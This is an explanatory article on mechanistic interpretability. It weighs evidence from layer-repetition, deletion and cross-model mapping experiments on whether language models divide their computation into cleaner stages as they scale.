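# Does the internal division of computation in language models become cleaner with scale?

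## What would it mean for a model's computation to be cleanly divided?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and eighty or more in some large ones. Layers near the input mostly process words and their immediate neighbours, those in the middle represent more abstract properties of the text, and those near the output prepare the prediction of the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, have found versions of this division of labour in many models. They disagree about how scale affects it, where scale means the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

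The plainest recent statement on the matter comes from Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, a blog post about experiments that repeat blocks of a model's layers. In smaller models, Ng wrote, encoding the input, reasoning about it and decoding the result into words seem more entangled, with each function spread across the whole stack. As models get larger, their "functional anatomy becomes more separated". Ng's explanation is that bigger models have more "space" in which general-purpose reasoning machinery can develop. This is an impression formed over many experiments, and it competes with three other answers:

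1. The division becomes cleaner with scale, as Ng holds.
2. The pattern stays the same and a deeper model stretches it over more layers, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, concluded after matching the layers of a shallow model to those of a deeper one.
3. Circuits, the sets of components that together carry out one behaviour, spread out as models grow, which Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, calls the standard assumption and observed on one task in Pythia, a family of open models.
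4. Architecture and training matter more than size: Venkatesh found larger differences between Pythia and the Qwen2.5 family than within either, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer middle stage in Qwen models than in one of Google's Gemma models.

Here, a model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together, with a similar design and training recipe.

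### The parts of a model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Its depth is the number of layers. The vector passes up through the layers and each layer adds something to it, so researchers call it the residual stream. With some normalising steps left out, one layer does this:

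next state = current state + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several attention heads, each moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) then works on each token separately. Each of its units, called neurons, computes one number from the residual stream, and the layer adds a combination of these numbers back into the stream.

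Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the vector for the original token plus everything the layers so far have written. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as central to the field. This additive structure lets a researcher isolate what one component contributed. It also means that whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream, where every later layer can read it, until some layer writes its opposite.

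A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. It usually corresponds to a direction in the model's activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input), which need not line up with any single neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are no more features than neurons. If it is right, its bearing on Ng's remark about space is ambiguous, because a wider model could give each feature more room, or it could store more features and end up just as crowded.

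Width and depth do not always increase together as models get larger. Among the models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, and those with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion both have 32. The largest GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has 48 layers but only 1.5 billion parameters. A comparison of small and large models may therefore reflect differences in width, depth or both.

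### Finding out what a part does

Three methods recur in this literature. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations at one layer. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average or the value from a different input, and measures how much performance drops.

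Only ablation and activation patching, a close relative that swaps in activations from another run, test for causal effects. A successful probe shows that information is present, but later layers may never use it. A powerful enough probe can even succeed on noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and subtract its score. The logit lens can also miss information because, as Barez and colleagues explain, intermediate layers may hold it in a format that the output step cannot read. An answer that first becomes visible at layer 30 may therefore have been present at layer 20.

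Ablation can also understate a component's importance. If performance holds up after a component is removed, another component may have taken over work that the first one normally does. This matters especially when comparing models of different sizes, because if larger models have more of these backups, their individual components will look less important even where the normal computation has not changed.

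### Five properties that could change separately

"Cleaner" can mean at least five things: (a) sharp boundaries between stages, (b) little interference between stages, (c) separate components for separate abilities, (d) compact circuits, and (e) the same organisation across inputs, training runs and model sizes. A model can have any of them without the others.

A stage is a run of neighbouring layers that do one kind of work, and property (a) is how abruptly one stage gives way to the next. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages. In detokenization, early layers join word fragments into whole words and names. Feature engineering then builds up more abstract properties of the text, without much progress towards a prediction. Prediction ensembling turns those properties into candidates for the next token, and residual sharpening suppresses leftover information that would make the choice less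 clear. Each stage has its own observable signs. During feature engineering, for instance, probes become markedly more accurate while the logit lens shows little. According to the summary in *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), attention dominates at this point and MLPs dominate afterwards. The stages develop during training. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) follows a model as it learns an artificial language. Only the model's first layers are active early in training, and an arrangement with the most deeply encoded information in the middle develops later.

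Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that two stages can run at the same time, so sharpness is a matter of degree. Some boundaries are still sharp. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's addition relative to what the stream already holds drops steeply around the middle. At about the same point, the layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the stream to mostly strengthening it. If (a) rose with scale, such changes would take up a smaller share of the model's depth, and different signs of a boundary would change at the same place. The share is the right comparison because models differ in their number of layers. A change spread over 3 of 12 layers is as sharp as one spread over 20 of 80, since both take up a quarter of the depth. Researchers therefore often give a layer's position as its relative depth, a fraction of the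 total.

Stages with sharp boundaries can still interfere with each other, which is the subject of (b). They share one residual stream, and the need for a sharpening stage suggests that old material becomes noise for the layers near the output. Csordás and colleagues measure influence between layers by skipping one layer and recording how much each later layer's addition changes, as a fraction of its normal size. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the addition itself. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changes later layers' additions far less than skipping one in the first half, although the second-half layers matter a good deal for the prediction. If (b) rose, a grid of these effects for all pairs of layers would break up into blocks, with strong effects within a stage and weak effects between stages. The effects between stages cannot fall to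 zero, because a decoding stage needs the result of the reasoning before it, and the measure alone does not distinguish this necessary dependence from interference.

Property (c) is usually called modularity. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares it to beauty in art, which everybody values and nobody can quite define. The study found that a network's wiring can fall into fairly distinct groups without its functions dividing along the same lines. The strictest test of modularity is double dissociation, a method from neuroscience in which damage to one set of parts impairs one ability and spares a second, and damage to another set does the reverse. If modularity rose with scale, ablating the components of one ability would harm that ability more, and the others less, in larger models than in smaller ones.

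Whether a model's computation is cleanly divided depends on what counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three levels. Abilities may occupy separate neurons, separate subspaces (sets of directions in the activations) that a rotation reveals, or separate subspaces that appear only after a more general linear transformation, in which the directions need not be at right angles. They tested small recurrent networks that had learned eleven cognitive tasks and used a smooth activation function called tanh. Their index of double dissociation between two of the tasks was 0.00 for neurons, which alone would suggest that the networks were not modular, but 0.37 after rotation and 0.47 after the general transformation.

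For (d), Venkatesh uses "heads-to-80%", the number of attention heads that researchers must ablate, one by one and most damaging first, before the model loses 80% of its performance on a task. One such task is to continue a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over a mango; the right continuation is the name of the recipient, Mary. A low count means a compact circuit. Compactness can also be measured as a share of all heads, and the two measures can disagree about whether it rises with scale. On a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, the count rose from 22 in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to 28 in the 6.9-billion one. But the smaller model has 384 heads and the larger 1,024, so the share fell from about 6% to 3%. Whether that circuit "spread out" therefore depends partly on which measure is used. The count matters to a person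 who has to inspect the heads one by one, while the share better reflects how the model's capacity is allocated.

The last property, (e), is a relation between cases, which can be inputs or separately trained models. Across inputs, a model has this property if it uses the same components for easy and hard versions of a task. Venkatesh found that the most important heads for recalling facts changed with the difficulty of the facts in the two larger Pythia models he tested, but not in Qwen2.5. Across training runs and sizes, the property holds if separately trained models arrive at the same solution. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models develop the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge, and judge the weak form better supported. Agreement between models would rise with scale if two large models from different random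 starting points resembled each other more than two small ones do, or if the differences between neighbouring sizes shrank towards the top of a family. Property (e) doesn't require computation to be cleanly divided, because every training run could produce the same tangled computation.

### Two invented models

A model can have one of these properties without another. For example, two imaginary models might each have 12 layers of 100 neurons and be equally good at adding numbers and at making verbs agree with their subjects.

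In Model A, layers 1 to 6 only read the input and layers 7 to 12 only prepare the output, but every neuron serves both addition and agreement. In Model B, half of the neurons in every layer serve addition and the other half serve agreement, but there is no clear boundary between the reading and output stages, because the share of each layer's work spent on reading falls evenly from 100% in layer 1 to zero in layer 12.

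We can measure (a) as the largest drop in reading work between one layer and the next. For (c), we can ablate the 50 neurons in each layer that matter most for addition, and we assume that this lowers accuracy by 40 points on any task that relies on those neurons.

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drop in reading work between neighbouring layers | 100 points | about 9 points |
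| Accuracy lost on addition after the ablation | 40 points | 40 points |
| Accuracy lost on agreement after the same ablation | 40 points | 0 points |

Model A does clearly better on (a) but fails on (c), and Model B does the reverse. If Model B were the small member of a family and Model A the large one, accurate measurements would lead a researcher who studied stages to report that computation becomes cleaner with scale, and one who studied neurons to report that it becomes messier.

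Model A may be less mixed than it looks. Suppose its neurons come in pairs, with one neuron carrying the sum of an addition signal and an agreement signal, and the other carrying the difference. Ablating either neuron harms both tasks. But adding the two neurons' activations gives the addition signal alone, and subtracting them gives the agreement signal, so ablating one of these combined directions harms only one task. Saha and colleagues look for this kind of structure with their rotations.

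Real models show similar splits. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found that the most important neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The three sets of neurons hardly overlapped, so reasoning would appear as one region on a map of layers but three on a map of neurons. Results can also differ within a single study. In *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), larger models' representations were more entangled than smaller models' for individual tokens and parts of speech, but less entangled for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

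Seen this way, some of the four answers are compatible. Ng's claim is mostly about (a) and (b). As a model grows, its transition from encoding to reasoning could become sharper even if each behaviour within the reasoning stage used more heads, so more spread-out circuits would not be evidence against Ng's claim. The conflict between Ng and Csordás and colleagues is harder to resolve. If a deeper model stretches the same pattern in proportion, the transition between stages takes up the same share of the depth at every size, so the boundaries do not become sharper.

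## Do larger models have sharper stages when layers are repeated, skipped or swapped?

If a model's layers fall into stages, repeating or removing layers within one stage should do less damage than repeating or removing layers across a boundary. Layers within a stage read and write roughly the same kind of residual stream, so each can process its own output or a neighbour's. Repeating a block that crosses a boundary feeds late-stage output to early-stage layers in place of their usual input. The changes a model tolerates therefore show roughly where its stages are, and comparing these changes across model sizes directly tests Ng's claim.

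### Ng's layer-repetition experiments

Ng calls the method RYS, for "Repeat Your Self". With layers numbered from 0, a pair (i, j) stands for a model that runs layers 0 to j−1 as usual, then jumps back to layer i and continues to the end. Layers i to j−1 run twice, with the same weights and no further training. In a five-layer model, the pair (1, 3) gives the order 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. A model with N layers allows N(N+1)/2 pairs. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B has 72 billion parameters and 80 layers, which gives 3,240 pairs, or 3,241 variants including the unmodified model.

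Ng scored every variant on two small tests. The first has 16 maths questions, mostly roots and products of large numbers. The model must answer them without written working and gets partial credit for correct digits. In the second, EQ-Bench, the model reads descriptions of social scenes and rates how strongly a character feels each of four emotions. The two tests have little in common, so a block that improves both scores probably does something fairly general.

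The best variant was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice and so has 87 layers. In mid-2024 it took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by six benchmarks. Its average score was 2.6% higher than the unmodified model's. The largest gains were 17.7% on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories, and 8.2% on competition maths. Its score fell by 2.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output. Ng used none of these benchmarks to choose among the 3,241 variants, so picking a lucky one cannot explain the gains. The fall on IFEval suggests that repeating these layers helps some abilities at the expense of others.

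Ng inferred the stages from the map as a whole. Repeating layers near the input or output mostly made the model worse, and the blocks that helped when repeated lay in between. Repeating a single layer almost never helped, but repeating seven together did. Ng concluded from this that the middle layers form units of several layers that have to run as a whole.

The second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (March 2026), tests this on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. The best single block was (24, 35), which repeats layers 24 to 34. It raised the maths score by 0.12 and the EQ score by 0.09, both on scales from 0 to 1. Ng then remeasured about 400 of the best candidates on 120 maths questions and 139 emotional scenes. On these larger tests (26, 34) was best, with gains of 0.03 and 0.10, so the best combined gain from a single block shrank from 0.21 to 0.13. Sixteen questions are too few to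 rank thousands of variants reliably, so the top result in such a search is partly due to luck.

The larger tests also weaken the comparison with a recipe. Repeating layer 33 alone gave a combined gain of 0.112, which is 87% of the gain from the best block, even though that block added eight times as many layers. Ng takes this as a sign of a small core unit around layers 30 to 34. That is possible, but such a unit would hardly be indivisible, since repeating just one of its layers gives most of the benefit.

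### Comparing sizes

Ng's remark about entangled small models is based on attempts with several smaller models, and no single block helped across tasks in any of them. The posts don't systematically compare sizes within one family. The failure could mean that small models have blurred stages, or that they did too badly on the 16 maths questions for a modest improvement to show. The method did work at 27 billion parameters, so the change Ng describes would have to happen below that size.

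Hobbyists have since run the method on smaller models. *One Layer, +12%*, from Austin's Nerdy Things, scored all 667 variants of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, on Ng's original questions. The three zones are clear. Repeating wide blocks that begin in the first few layers produces garbage, as does repeating layers near the end, and the helpful repeats lie between about layer 5 and layer 27. At the early boundary, repeats go from helpful to very harmful within one or two layers, at most 6% of the model's depth. The author judged this drop even more abrupt than at 27 billion parameters. On property (a), this small model's boundaries are at least as sharp as the larger one's.

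The author nevertheless agrees with Ng that small models are less specialised, because 14 of 35 single-layer repeats beat the unmodified 4B model, whereas such repeats rarely helped at 27B. This is weak evidence, because if most single repeats only shuffled a few answers at random, about half would beat the baseline by chance. Austin's Nerdy Things also contrasts an 11.9% gain from repeating layer 21 of the small model with a 1.5% gain from repeating layer 33 of the large one, but 1.5% appears to be the increase in model size that Ng lists for that repeat. The gains in combined score are nearly the same, at 0.126 and 0.112.

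A further hobbyist project, *RYS on small language models*, applies one procedure to four sizes of the Qwen3 family and scores maths, emotional judgement and multi-step reasoning. For each size it reports one chosen block:

| Parameters | Layers | Layers added, and where the block starts | Blocks tested, out of all possible | Maths | EQ | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28 | 3, at 36% of depth | not given | +6.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
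| 1.7 billion | 28 | 3, at 25% | 51 of 406 | +9.1% | +0.94 | −6% |
| 8 billion | 36 | 3, at 44% | 117 of 666 | +6.7% | −1.17 | +23.5% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 8, at 31% | 63 of 2,080 | +4.5% | +0.04 | +18% |

Only the 32-billion-parameter model has a block that improves all three scores, as Ng would predict. But its EQ gain of 0.04 is practically zero, and an equally small loss would erase the pattern. The search also covered about an eighth of the possible blocks at 1.7 billion parameters but only 3% at 32 billion. The maths gains do not tend to increase with model size.

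In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) mapped the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 more carefully. They repeated and skipped every contiguous block of layers and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in academic subjects. Repeating or skipping a block with layers from both before and after layer 6 ruined accuracy. There was a second boundary at layer 25, after which skipping layers did little harm. Both boundaries matched places where the token predictions implied by each layer changed character. Those predictions can be measured without repeating any layers, so the match is evidence that the stages are not just an artefact of Ng's tests.

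The 4B and 8B models both have 36 layers and differ mainly in width. In both, the early boundary falls around the fifth or sixth layer, although the two studies used different tests. So a wider model of the same depth seems to begin its middle stage at about the same layer, and nothing suggests that the transition is sharper.

The best place to repeat layers doesn't change much with size either. It lies at 56 to 65% of the depth in the 72-billion-parameter model, 41 to 53% in the 27-billion one and about 60% in the 4-billion one. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) cites a best range of 45 to 60% for repeating layers without further training, across nine architectures. The best place depends partly on how success is measured. Lad and colleagues also repeated blocks of three and five layers in small models and saw gains at about 80 to 90% of the depth.

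### Does a second pass add reasoning or undo damage?

The main objection to Ng's interpretation is that the gains, though real, have a different cause. After learning to predict text, chat models are trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. If this post-training harmed their reasoning, or the way they state answers, running some layers twice might help by disrupting the harmful effects. The repeated block would then be one where disruption happens to help, and not necessarily a reasoning stage.

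Two findings by Sukthanker and Cameron fit this objection. First, they observed that post-trained models are over-confident, and that many repeats improve the probability a model assigns to held-out text only by flattening its predictions, which a simple rescaling of the output would also do. Second, when they corrected for this in choosing which block of Qwen3-8B to repeat, they found no statistically significant gain. Accuracy went from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (p = 0.06), and from 76.0% to 76.6% on the harder MATH-500 (p = 0.74).

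Westerhoff and colleagues also examined a system by Li and colleagues (2026) that chooses which layers to skip or repeat for each question. Its advantage came from repairing badly formatted answers, and one fixed pattern of skips and repeats, applied to every question, did better than the system. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the system's first choice in all six models was to run the layers as usual, with no skips or repeats. A suitable pattern did correct some wrong answers, but undoing a single skip or repeat usually made the answer wrong again.

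Formatting may also explain one of the most striking replications. *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training* reports that repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, raised its accuracy on 50 logic puzzles from 22% to 76%. Each puzzle has five possible answers, so 22% is about what guessing would give. A capable model that improves from chance to 76% with unchanged weights could probably already solve the puzzles but wasn't giving its answers in the expected form.

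Repetition also helps base models, which have only learned to predict text, according to Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, so its benefit does not come only from undoing post-training. They repeated the attention part of one layer at a time in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and scored the models on ten tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. A single repeat in the first tenth of the model raised scores by 8.8% on average, while repeats in the middle had mixed effects and late ones tended to hurt. Brief checks on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave average gains of 8.4% and 6.8% from repeating the first layer, so the benefit did not grow with size. Eyal and colleagues concluded that the benefit depends more on the task than on the size of the model.

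This answers only part of the objection. The gains came from the opposite end of the model from where Ng's account would suggest, in layers where repeating a wide block ruins a chat model. Two differences in method may explain the contrast. Rerunning only the attention part gathers context again without transforming each token a second time. The scoring also compared the probabilities of given answer options, so a model could score well even if it could no longer write a coherent sentence. So some repeats help for reasons unrelated to post-training, but it is unclear whether Ng's middle blocks are among them. Mapping the same model before and after post-training would test this directly.

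Sukthanker and Cameron came close to such a test by training base models to use the repeated layers. They added a repeated block to Qwen3.5 base models of three sizes, trained each on worked examples of reasoning, and compared it with a twin that had the same training without the repeat:

| Parameters | Layers run, without and with the repeat | Accuracy of twin | Accuracy with repeat | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
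| 0.8 billion | 24, 30 | 44.2% | 48.3% | below 0.001 |
| 4 billion | 32, 40 | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| 9 billion | 32, 40 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 0.21 |

Only the smallest model gained. Some of its advantage came from finishing answers that would otherwise have hit the length limit, but it still led by 2.5 points with equal compute when a rule forced both models to finish in time. The larger models didn't gain even where they had room to improve. On harder benchmarks, where the 4-billion-parameter model solves fewer than half of the problems, longer training with a repeat changed its accuracy by less than a point.

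Sukthanker and Cameron ran a related experiment on the 4-billion-parameter model that is relevant to the idea of undoing harm. They trained the model to use its extra passes while keeping its ordinary output close to the original. Accuracy hardly changed when they did this before post-training, but it fell from 60.3% to 51.0% when they did it afterwards, so in this case a second pass made the post-trained model less accurate.

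According to Ng, larger models have a more self-contained reasoning stage, so they should benefit more from running it twice. These results show the opposite trend. They don't refute Ng's account, because all three models are much smaller than those in which Ng had success, and a weak model may have more to gain from extra computation. But they do show that the benefit of repeating layers is a poor measure of how cleanly a model separates its stages, since a model can have a distinct reasoning stage and still gain nothing from running it twice if one pass is enough.

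The failures are also hard to interpret. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) attributes the damage from simple repetition to activations shifting away from what the layers received in training. Repeating layers can cause this shift without crossing a boundary between stages, for example by adding the same large update twice.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can also look for stages by removing or reordering layers. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Lad and colleagues took four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and either deleted one layer at a time or swapped it with the next. They compared the resulting predictions on a million tokens of text with those of the intact model. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their top predictions. Changing the first layer severely damaged the predictions of every model, and in some models changing the last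 layer did almost as much damage. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one, so adjacent layers can to some degree work in either order.

This uneven sensitivity led them to propose the four stages from detokenization to residual sharpening, and they looked for signs of each in 16 models from five families:

- **Detokenization:** attention in the early layers goes mainly to nearby tokens, and certain early heads join the pieces of a split word.
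- **Feature engineering:** a probe that judges whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences becomes more accurate until about the middle of the model and less accurate after it.
- **Prediction ensembling:** neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the depth.
- **Residual sharpening:** neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber them in the final layers, where the MLPs also make their largest additions to the stream.

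These signs appear across the study's models, which range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Small models therefore have recognisable stages, which counts against a strong version of Ng's claim, that every function in them is spread over the whole stack. The study doesn't rule out a milder version, because its largest model has only about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2-72B.

Across the sizes they tested, the differences that Lad and colleagues describe depend more on model family than on size. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are nearly the same size, but GPT-2 XL has twice as many layers. Both move from the second stage to the third about halfway through their layers. GPT-2 XL changes more smoothly from layer to layer, and the attention heads in its second half do more overlapping work. Lad and colleagues suspect that both the extra layers and differences in training contribute, such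 as GPT-2's use of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 are the same size and depth, but Phi-1 has fewer of the neurons that promote particular tokens and approaches its final prediction more gradually.

Depth also distorts comparisons of how much deleting a layer harms performance. One layer is 8% of a 12-layer model and 2% of a 48-layer model, so the deletion should harm the deeper model less even if both are organised the same way. A fair comparison between sizes would remove the same share of layers from each model.

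### Why tolerance is weak evidence of separation

Before Lad and colleagues, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other hardly affected the quality of predictions. According to Westerhoff and colleagues' summary, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared activations between layers and found that the early and final layers are distinct while the middle ones share a common representation. Two other papers aimed to make models smaller and faster. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argued that layers are more redundant than one would expect. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2025), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some models, retrained them a little to repair the damage, and found minimal loss on question-answering tests.

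These results are compatible with clean stages but don't demonstrate them. Suppose layers 20 and 21 both promote the right answer and either is enough. The model then loses the answer only if both are deleted. Now suppose instead that layer 20 is needed only for French. Deleting it would greatly lower the model's score on a French test without affecting its score on an English one. An experimenter who deletes single layers and tests only in English would see no effect in either case, although only the second has separate parts doing separate work. Telling the two cases apart requires deleting layers together and testing several abilities.

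A layer may also be dispensable because it does very little. If h is the residual stream that reaches a layer and f(h) is what the layer adds, then:

- normal output = h + f(h)
- output if skipped = h
- output if repeated = h + f(h) + f(h + f(h))

If a layer adds f(h) to the residual stream h, skipping it leaves out f(h), and repeating it adds an extra f(h + f(h)), which is close to f(h) when the first addition barely changes the stream. Both errors are then about as small as the layer's contribution, so a layer that is safe to delete is also safe to repeat. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) makes the same connection. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of a model add relatively little to the stream, so if a model tolerates changes across a wide region there, the reason may be small updates rather than a stage.

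More recent pruning studies have looked for the source of the redundancy. *When Attention Collapses* attributes it to attention in deeper layers, which in many models degenerates into nearly the same simple pattern for every token. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* reports that Llama-3-70B lost only 1.8% of its performance when half of its attention layers were removed, whereas removing MLP layers was catastrophic. The same study found redundant attention even in untrained, randomly initialised models. At least some of a model's tolerance for missing layers therefore comes from its architecture, so a large model that tolerates more deletions than a small one does not necessarily have a cleaner division of computation.

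## Do deeper models add new stages or stretch the old ones?

Suppose a developer trains one model with 28 layers and another with 48. The extra 20 layers could do work that the smaller model doesn't do, such as combining the results of its last layers into something more abstract. The first 28 layers of the two models would then correspond roughly one to one. Or the deeper model could do the same work in smaller steps, so that layer 14 of the small model, halfway up, corresponds to layer 24 of the large one. A third possibility, which fits Ng's view best, is that reading the input and preparing the output take the same small number of layers in any model, and all the extra layers go to the reasoning in between.

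### The change halfway up

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten GSM8K problems. They located the switch from erasing to strengthening, about halfway up the model, by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's addition and the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A negative value means the layer removes some of what is in the stream, a positive value means it strengthens what is there, and a value near zero means it writes something new.

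The relative size of the additions drops at the same point, and some of that drop is expected. The stream grows as layers add to it, so an addition of constant size makes up a smaller share of it in later layers. Weight decay, a common training technique, discourages those layers from compensating with larger weights. But these effects alone would produce a gradual decline, not a steep drop halfway through the model.

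To find out what the second half does, the researchers skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain point in the text and measured what changed at later tokens. If a layer computes an intermediate result that later tokens need, skipping it should disturb those tokens. Skipping layers in the first half disturbed them, but skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Near the midpoint, the logit lens also begins to converge on the model's final prediction. The second half therefore seems to adjust next-token probabilities while producing little that the model reuses.

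The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 also have the drop near the middle, and Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters have a weaker form of the same pattern. In Qwen3-32B, however, the early layers hardly build on each other's results from earlier tokens, and the model starts to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40 of 64. It is the only model in the study that is organised differently from smaller members of its family, and nobody has established whether its size is the reason.

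If layers build on one another's results, harder problems should require more of them. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later tokens. If only layers 10 and 20 had an effect, and their effects were equal, the score would be 15. They computed it for competition problems from the MATH dataset, grouped by difficulty, and for questions from MQuAKE, which require linking a known number of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of links, though each level had only 20 examples. On individual arithmetic problems, they also replaced the stream at one token with an uninformative average to see up to which layer the model still used that token. The model used all the tokens until about its middle layers, including those for later steps of the calculation. If it had worked through the steps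 in order, it would have used the tokens for later steps in later layers too.

### Matching a 28-layer model to a 48-layer one

The most direct test of stretching compares Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers, to Qwen2.5-14B, with 48. For each of the 28 × 48 = 1,344 pairs of layers, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map that takes the small model's residual stream for a token and predicts the large model's. They scored each map by its relative error:

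error = size of (actual vector − predicted vector) / size of actual vector

A linear map can rotate, rescale and combine directions, but it can't add nonlinear computation. A low error therefore means that the small model already has most of the same information at that layer, in a form that needs only a linear transformation.

The errors form a grid, with the small model's layers along one side and the large model's along the other. The good matches ran from corner to corner, so layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best. Csordás and colleagues based their conclusion about stretching on this diagonal. If the large model did the small model's work first and then something new, the good matches would run from the pair (1, 1) to (28, 28), and none of the small model's layers would predict layers 29 to 48 well.

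This is good evidence about the overall layout, but it comes from a single pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. The 14-billion-parameter model is also wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. The diagonal shows which layers match best but doesn't measure how much of the large model's activity the maps failed to predict. A new computation occupying only a few directions in the stream would hardly raise the error, even if the model depended on it for its hardest problems.

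### A fixed fraction or a fixed number of layers?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned the switch from erasing to strengthening into a single number. They average the cosine similarities for attention, MLPs and whole layers, and define a model's effective depth as the layer where this average goes from negative to positive. They count layers from 0, so the ratio of effective to total depth is (effective depth + 1) / number of layers. For the Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions, the results on GSM8K were:

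| Parameters | Layers | Effective depth | Ratio | Layers after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 20 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 20 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 32 | 0.69 | 15 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 | 0.73 | 17 |

The two smallest models have the same number of layers but different widths, and the switch comes at the same layer in both. From the smallest model to the largest, the total number of layers grows by a factor of 2.3 and the number after the switch by 2.4, so the layers after the switch make up a nearly fixed fraction of the total. If there were always seven layers after the switch, it would come at 0.89 of the depth of the 64-layer model.

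In a later post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?*, Ng gave four models eight sentences on different topics, each in eight languages, and compared the activations for every pair of sentences at each layer. In the middle layers, activations were more alike for two sentences with the same meaning in different languages than for two sentences in the same language about different things. The reverse was true near the input and output. Ng remarked that all four models seem to use about 15 layers to turn reasoning back into text, whatever their depth, which would leave deeper models more layers for reasoning. The models have between 36 and 92 layers, so 15 layers would be 42% of the shallowest and 16% of the deepest.

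The estimate is rough. In the one model for which Ng gives the boundaries, the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, decoding begins at about layer 45 and takes nearly 20 layers. The four models come from four developers, and differences in training could hide or imitate an effect of depth. The two studies also measure different events. Ng looks for when the language of the answer becomes prominent again, while Hu and colleagues look for when layers start to reinforce what is already in the stream. A model could begin to reinforce an answer well before selecting French or Hindi words for it, so one of these points could stay at a fixed fraction of the depth while the other stayed at a fixed distance from the end.

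The full results of Hu and colleagues also fit a fixed fraction less closely than the GSM8K ratios do. If the fraction were fixed, going from 48 to 64 layers would add a third to the number of layers after the switch. That number rose only from 15 to 17 on GSM8K and from 17 to 20 on AIME24, a set of math contest problems. It stayed at 20 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. A fixed number of layers fits this last increase in size at least as well. Over the whole range of sizes, a fixed fraction still fits better, since the two 28-layer models have only 10 or 11 layers after the switch on HellaSwag.

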